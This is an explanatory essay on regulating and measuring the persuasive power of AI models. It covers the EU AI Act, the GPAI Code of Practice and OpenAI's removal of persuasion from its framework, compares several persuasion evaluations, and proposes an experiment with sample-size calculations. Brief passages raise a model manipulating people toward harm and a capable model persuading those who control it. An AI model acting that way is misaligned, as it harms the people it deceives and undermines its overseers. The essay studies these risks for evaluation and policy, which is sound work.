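Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

This wording does not require a false statement, so paltering could count as a deceptive technique. A violation would be harder to prove, because a regulator would have to show that the message changed a decision and that significant harm was at least likely, while most experiments measure opinions. Article 5 also does not set a test or a score that a model must pass.

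The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) deals more directly with testing. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Dementaviciute and colleagues explain that signatories that develop the most capable models promise to assess several systemic risks, including harmful manipulation. This is why OpenAI's legal document includes manipulation, although the company had already dropped persuasion from its own framework.

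The code's definition covers attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. It doesn't set a numerical threshold like the Shanghai laboratory's 60%. A company can therefore choose a task on which its model scores low, and because results from different tests agree only weakly, that score would reveal little about other tasks. Dementaviciute and colleagues advise regulators to ask which tasks a company used, what it told the model to do and how it scored refusals.

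The International AI Safety Report 2026, a research review by an international group of experts, also lists manipulation and influence operations among the malicious uses of AI. It informs governments but doesn't bind companies.

### Is persuasion a severe risk?

The case against starts with how companies define severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reserves the term for harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. To be tracked, a risk must also be plausible, measurable, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

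Much of the evidence suggests that political persuasion falls short of this standard. Most of the opinion change in experiments fades within months, and eight weeks of covert persuasion barely changed anyone's views. People gave up new conspiracy beliefs when a second model corrected them. Propaganda also existed long before chatbots. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research organisation, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI may now see persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

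A threshold based on persuasiveness alone could also do harm. AI models can use the same ability to spread conspiracy theories or debunk them, so the threshold would restrict both.

An election result stands even after voters' opinions drift back. A one-point shift can decide a close race, but it would rarely cause damage measurable in deaths or dollars. OpenAI's definition of severe harm therefore excludes most damage to democracy, however strong the evidence. Its test for newness also includes cost and scale, and AI may now let a few people run a campaign that once needed thousands of paid writers.

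Average effects can also hide the most dangerous cases. If a model persuaded one person in 1,000 to commit a massacre and left the other 999 unmoved, its average effect would be close to zero. This is the best argument for measuring a model's willingness to attempt such persuasion, as Kowal and colleagues do, because no experiment could safely measure whether it succeeds.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called OpenAI's reasons for removing the persuasion category "entirely unpersuasive". He argues that OpenAI treats persuasion as an ordinary, reversible problem, and he doesn't expect it to stay that way as models improve. A far more capable model might, for example, persuade the people or AI systems responsible for controlling it.

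No experiment so far has found persuasion close to that strength, which is a good reason not to treat current models as severe persuasion threats. It is a weaker reason to stop testing, because regular tests could show a company that the ability is growing, while monitoring would reveal this only through misuse the company caught.

### What each assessment measures

The table compares seven risk assessments and one set of academic experiments on five questions. These include whether each one separately measures the effect or use of true information, false claims and reframing, whether it measures the effect on real people, and whether it compares political sides.

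| Assessment | True information | False claims | Reframing | Effect on people | Political sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's experiments on manipulation | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Attempt to Persuade Evaluation | No | No | No | No | No |
| Shanghai laboratory, 2025, with people | No | No | No | Yes, without a comparison group | No |
| Shanghai laboratory, 2026, with simulated voters | No | No | No | No | No |
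| Sales task, Zaman and colleagues | Yes, counts accurate answers | Yes | Partly, counts misleading answers | No | No |
| False-answer test, Dementaviciute and colleagues | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| xAI's codeword game | No | No | No | No | No |
| Election experiments, Lin and colleagues | Partly, removes facts and reasoning together | Partly | No, mixes omissions into the accuracy score | Yes | Yes |

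None of the seven risk assessments compares political sides, so a model that argued much better for one party could pass them all. The election experiments come closest to covering all five questions, but they had too few participants to detect a small difference between the sides.

### A design that would answer all five questions

A single experiment could cover all five questions by extending the earlier proposal for comparing reframing, true facts and false claims:

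1. As in that proposal, everyone first learns the same short list of facts about a political issue. They then give an opinion from 0 (furthest right) to 100 (furthest left).
2. A random draw sends half of the participants to talk with the model about something nonpolitical. The rest hear it argue for the left-wing or the right-wing position, using only new true facts, only invented claims, or only a reframing of the list.
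3. Participants give their opinion again and say what they believe about the policy's effects. Anyone who heard invented claims then gets a correction.
4. Fact-checkers from both parties rate every claim. They also judge whether each message leaves a false impression, which shows whether the models kept to their instructions.

The researchers should hold the draw separately for left-leaning and right-leaning participants, so that both groups hear both sides. They should choose issues on which the average starting opinion is near 50, so that both sides have similar room to move people. Before recruiting anyone, they should let the model argue for each side without restrictions and check its claims. This would show whether its claims are more accurate for one side when nobody chooses its tactics.

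Detecting a 1-point difference between the sides takes a very large sample. Suppose the average opinion afterwards is 58 among people who heard left-wing arguments, 43 among those who heard right-wing ones and 50 in the comparison group. The left-wing arguments moved people by 8 points and the right-wing ones by 7, so the difference is

(58 − 50) − (50 − 43) = 58 + 43 − 2 × 50 = 1 point.

The comparison group's average counts twice, so any error in it counts twice as well. If σ is the standard deviation of opinions and the *n*s are the sizes of the three groups, the standard error of the difference is

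σ × √(1/*n*(left) + 1/*n*(right) + 4/*n*(comparison)).

For a given number of participants, the standard error is smallest when the comparison group is twice as large as each of the other two groups, so half of the participants go there. An 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference requires a standard error of about 1/2.8, or 0.36 points. With a standard deviation of 30 points, that takes about 113,000 conversations.

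Adjusting for earlier opinions reduces this number considerably. If opinions before and after have a correlation of 0.8, the unexplained standard deviation falls to

30 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 18 points,

and the requirement falls to about 41,000 conversations.

The number of issues matters too, because one side may have better arguments on a particular issue. If the true difference between the sides varies across issues with a standard deviation of 3 points, the experiment would need about 63,000 conversations on 200 issues to estimate the average difference across political issues. With fewer than about 70 issues, no number of participants would be enough.

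By comparison, Chen and colleagues estimated each model's effect on minimum-wage opinions with a standard error of 0.014, or 1.4 points out of 100. Even if they had measured the effect of each side's arguments that precisely, they could not have reliably detected a difference between the sides smaller than about 5.5 points. But 63,000 conversations is realistic, since the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues were similar in size and covered even more issues. Having each person discuss several issues would also reduce the number of people to recruit.

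With 63,000 conversations, each combination of political side and type of message would have 5,250. The experiment could then detect a difference of about 0.7 points between two types of message, such as true facts and invented claims. If the sample had equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning voters, it could also detect a difference of about 0.6 points in how far the two groups move. Within one type of message, the difference between the sides would have to be about 1.3 points to be detected. To test whether a truth constraint gives one side a 1-point advantage, the researchers would therefore need a larger experiment, or one that left out the other two types of message.
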